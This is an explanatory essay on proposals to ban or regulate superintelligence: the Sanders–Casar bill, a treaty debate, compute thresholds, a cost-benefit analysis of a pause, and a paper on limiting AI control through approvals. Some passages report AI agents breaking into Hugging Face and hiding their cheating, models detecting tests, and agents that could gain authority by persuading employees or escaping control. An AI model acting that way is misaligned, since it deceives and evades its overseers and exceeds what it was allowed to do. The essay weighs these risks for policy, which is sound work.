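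The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees of several AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

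Most of the trouble comes from a further ban on systems that show any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes one of them, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and mentions another, getting around restrictions to hack into computers. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the list also includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying one's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

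Reason objects that this would outlaw existing AI, and the sponsors' own press release supports the objection. In it, Sanders and Casar wrote that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The word "greatly" leaves room to argue about how much acceleration is too much, but "automate" is unqualified. In the Hugging Face attack, which Sanders cited when he announced the bill, OpenAI's agents broke in and, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), tried to hide their cheating, so a single incident displayed two of the banned traits. Read literally, the deception clause would also cover the poker programs that have bluffed people for years.

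The objection is correct about the wording. The sponsors could answer that they want to stop today's most advanced AI anyway, but a pause that can be lifted is a different policy from a ban on possession.

The research clause also depends on one side of the dispute about self-improvement. Automated AI research is a precursor of superintelligence only if the returns to research are high enough and bottlenecks can be overcome, and the evidence on both is inconclusive. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, a term that the present bill uses once without defining it. If the term means any use of AI to improve AI, the leading companies are already doing it, but if it means AI development without people, the ban would change nothing for now.

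A loose definition does less damage when its legal consequences are milder. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025, also deals with systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains. But LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a programme to assess such systems, along with their ability to run on their own for long periods and to modify themselves to escape control. A company wrongly covered by the definition would have to take an unnecessary test under this bill, whereas it could face a criminal trial under the Sanders–Casar bill.

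### Miotti's treaty and Kaplan's reply

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the magazine Persuasion in 2026 for an international treaty banning superintelligence. Miotti says that systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are approaching a sharp transition to runaway superintelligence, after which they may escape control and possibly wipe out humanity. Governments would enforce the treaty by using satellites and other intelligence to look for very large data centres.

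Jerry Kaplan, who also rejects runaway self-improvement, replied in Persuasion that such a treaty would have nothing to ban. He holds that intelligence is a subjective judgment, "more like 'beauty' or 'virtue'", and that no one can measure and compare it between machines and people. In his view, no test can distinguish a superintelligent system from a current one, or research that leads towards superintelligence from research that doesn't. The only effective ban would therefore stop all advanced AI research and take the leading systems off the market.

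He also doubts that the satellites would help, because a large data centre might be mining bitcoin, processing Amazon orders or streaming films. He writes that treating every such building as an attempt at superintelligence is like assuming that all speedboats off South America are running drugs.

The speedboat comparison helps Miotti more than Kaplan. Coastguards can't tell from the air what a boat is carrying, so they stop and search suspicious ones. Satellites could similarly show treaty inspectors where to go. The treaty would depend on whether governments let the inspectors in, and on whether dangerous training runs continued to need buildings visible from space.

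Kaplan's point about measurement is stronger, since inspectors who agreed on every test result could still disagree about whether a system was superintelligent. But this is an objection to laws that use the word "superintelligent", and it does not show that legislators have nothing to regulate. Kaplan himself wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems.

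### Rules about named abilities

Suppose a law forbade companies to release any model that, working alone, could break into at least 10 of 20 replica hospital networks within a day. An inspector could apply it without a theory of intelligence, and would get the same result whether they thought the word "intelligence" was meaningless or believed it could be measured on a single scale. Kaplan's conceptual objection therefore does not apply to such a rule.

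It still has practical problems. Developers can design around a list. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 to 2004 identified many guns by features such as bayonet mounts, so manufacturers sold similar guns without them. A model's score also depends on the tools and time it gets, and perhaps on whether it detects that it is being tested, as Coxon says models now do. Regulators already deal with similar problems, such as cars that behave differently in emissions tests.

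Some abilities are also much harder to measure than hacking. A law could replace "greatly accelerate" with a number, for instance by forbidding AI that doubles a company's rate of progress. But METR's range for Anthropic in October was 1.3 to 3 times, so the company could have been well within that limit or far beyond it, and a court would have had to decide which.

Kaplan would rather restrict how people use AI than what it can do, because the same system that designs a deadly virus might design a universal vaccine. A rule about use preserves the vaccine, but it works badly against someone who doesn't fear punishment or when a single offence is catastrophic. A rule about release could handle those cases by letting only approved laboratories use the system.

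A ban on *development* faces another difficulty, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet. The Sanders–Casar bill would make companies submit plans beforehand, but officials would then have to predict what the finished model could do. This is why legislators like thresholds for computing power. A threshold of 10^25 operations is clear enough to satisfy Kaplan, but it doesn't measure intelligence.

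The threshold's weakness is that it measures the computing power used to train a model rather than the model's abilities. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms make training about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 6 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a year and less than 2 × 10^24 a year later, far below the threshold, with the same abilities. Officials can use computing power to decide which models to examine first, but they would have to keep lowering the threshold, and it can't replace tests of what the models do.

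### A precaution that costs 1% of the loss

People disagree about whether a danger this uncertain can justify even a well-drafted rule. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is no record of similar events and no accepted theory from which to calculate them. They favour resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage from many kinds of failure, including unexpected ones. The AI Futures Project replies that deep uncertainty is no reason to act as if the risk were zero.

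Astronomers can make well-founded estimates of the risk from an asteroid. In February 2025 they calculated from the orbit of the asteroid 2024 YR4 that it had about a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and within weeks more observations brought the chance close to zero. Nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence in this way, or make similar observations to settle disagreements about it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who backs the Sanders–Casar bill, told Cappelletti that an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Kaplan thinks it much more plausible that AI will save humanity than destroy it.

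The probability assigned to a disaster can reverse a policy decision, even when analysts agree on every other figure. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and a pause in AI development would certainly prevent it but would cost $100 billion, or 1% of the loss. An analyst who puts the risk at 0.1% expects the pause to save $10 billion, a tenth of its cost, and rejects it. An analyst who puts the risk at 10% expects the pause to save $1 trillion, ten times its cost, and supports it. The break-even probability is 1%, or 2% if the pause only halves the risk.

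Uncertainty about which analyst is right favours the more worried one. If you gave the worried analyst's estimate of 10% a 10% chance of being right, and the other's estimate of 0.1% a 90% chance, your overall estimate would be 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or 1.09%, just enough to justify the pause. This is the simplest form of the AI Futures point that people who don't know which expert to believe can't just use the lower figure.

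But the weights have no better basis than the numbers they combine. The costs are uncertain too. If a pause delayed a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic, it might cost far more than $100 billion, and Kaplan thinks such losses are likely. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right to distrust a policy that depends on one of these figures. Their argument is a weaker reason for inaction, because rejecting the pause also implies a probability estimate, in this case below 1%.

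Some measures are worth taking at either number. The table assumes that the security work would prevent the disaster, just as the pause would, and that the warning would be conclusive and come in time to impose the pause.

| Measure | Cost after savings on ordinary harm | Worth at a 0.1% risk | Worth at a 10% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | $100 billion | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| Security work that costs $100 billion and prevents $95 billion of ordinary crime | $5 billion | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
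| Early warning | $5 billion | $9.9 billion | $90 billion |

Policymakers can support security work, such as repairing software flaws and screening orders for dangerous DNA, without settling the dispute, because its benefits nearly justify the expense even if superintelligence never comes. This is the best argument for resilience, and someone who expects superintelligence soon can accept it as easily as Narayanan and Kapoor can.

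Both analysts would benefit from a warning because they could wait to decide on a pause until they knew whether it was needed. Without a warning, the less worried analyst would do nothing and expect to lose $10 billion. With one, that analyst would pay for the pause only in the one case in a thousand where it was needed, at an expected cost of $0.1 billion. The more worried analyst would pay $100 billion for an immediate pause without a warning, but would expect to pay only $10 billion with one. Both should therefore want outside evaluators to measure how fast AI research is accelerating, and companies to report it when their agents escape control. The warning would be worth less if AI improved very quickly. If an intelligence explosion took a few weeks, the evaluators' report might arrive too late for a pause to help.

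The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Kaplan supports requiring official approval for powerful systems, as the Sanders–Casar bill would. The two sides differ over what should happen in the meantime and whether any ban should be permanent. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that it prefers "a more measured approach".

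### Limiting control instead of intelligence

Another candidate for agreement is to stop regulating intelligence at all. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, a November paper, breaks an agent's ability to affect the world into three parts:

competence = IKC + KC + C

I stands for intelligence, K for relevant knowledge and C for control, meaning the actions an agent's permissions, tools and physical access allow. Each ranges from 0 to 1. IKC represents making discoveries and acting on them, KC represents following known procedures, and C alone represents the harm an agent with enough authority can do without understanding anything.

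A superintelligent agent with an I of 1, a K of 0.5 and a C of 0.2 has a competence of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.4. Halving its intelligence reduces this only to 0.35, while halving its control reduces it to 0.2. This apparently strong case for restricting control follows directly from the choice of formula, in which C appears in every term. The case would be weaker if intelligence could increase control, for example if an agent persuaded an employee to give it a password. Luuk accepts that this could happen and proposes that dangerous actions should need approval from several people through separate channels, so that an agent could not gain decisive authority through a single conversation.

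A computer simulation supports the idea of compulsory approvals. Simulated agents search for useful discoveries among many dead ends. More intelligent agents choose better ideas to test, but each test takes the same time for every agent. In the digital setting, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times faster than an ordinary one. When some steps needed approval, it finished only 2.8 times faster. As with other bottlenecks, a fixed delay takes up a larger share of a faster agent's time.

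Slow experiments had a larger effect. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a physical laboratory, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. But in the simulation, intelligence only helps in choosing what to test. A cleverer scientist might also invent a quicker test or work out the answer from old data. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration, not as a model of real AI systems, so the numbers should be treated only as illustrative.

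The paper's main concession is that these limits are weakest where everything is digital. Money transfers and changes to cloud servers can happen at machine speed. The remedy is to put "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring a physical key. AI research is largely digital too, so an intelligence explosion in software would begin in one of the areas where such delays protect people least, unless companies deliberately added delays to their own research.

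The paper is also less convincing on why governments shouldn't limit intelligence along with control and knowledge. Lowering intelligence delayed progress substantially in every simulated setting. Luuk answers that if a takeoff is fast, nobody can reduce a running system's intelligence quickly enough, and if it is slow, there is time for limits on control and knowledge to work. This is a good argument against relying on an emergency brake, but Miotti wants to prevent the system from being built. The paper's response to prevention is the older argument that weaker systems are less useful and that somebody else will build the stronger one, which is the problem a treaty is meant to address.

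Restrictions on control nevertheless have an advantage over every definition in the Sanders–Casar bill, because they apply regardless of how capable an agent is. OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Tighter permissions would have been sensible whether the agents were early superintelligences or, as Kaplan sees them, programs carrying out an assigned task. Restrictions on knowledge are harder to agree on, since leaving dangerous biology out of a model's training data may also make it less useful to people developing vaccines.

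Companies will resist some of these restrictions, because an agent that can act without approval is worth more to customers than one that must wait for it. People who expect superintelligence also have reason to think the restrictions are not enough. If every complicated system has a flaw that leads to decisive authority, and a superintelligence would find it, then restrictions on control would eventually fail. Luuk grants that safety would then depend entirely on alignment, or giving the AI goals that are safe for people. Supporters of a ban would add that not building a superintelligence is another way to stay safe.
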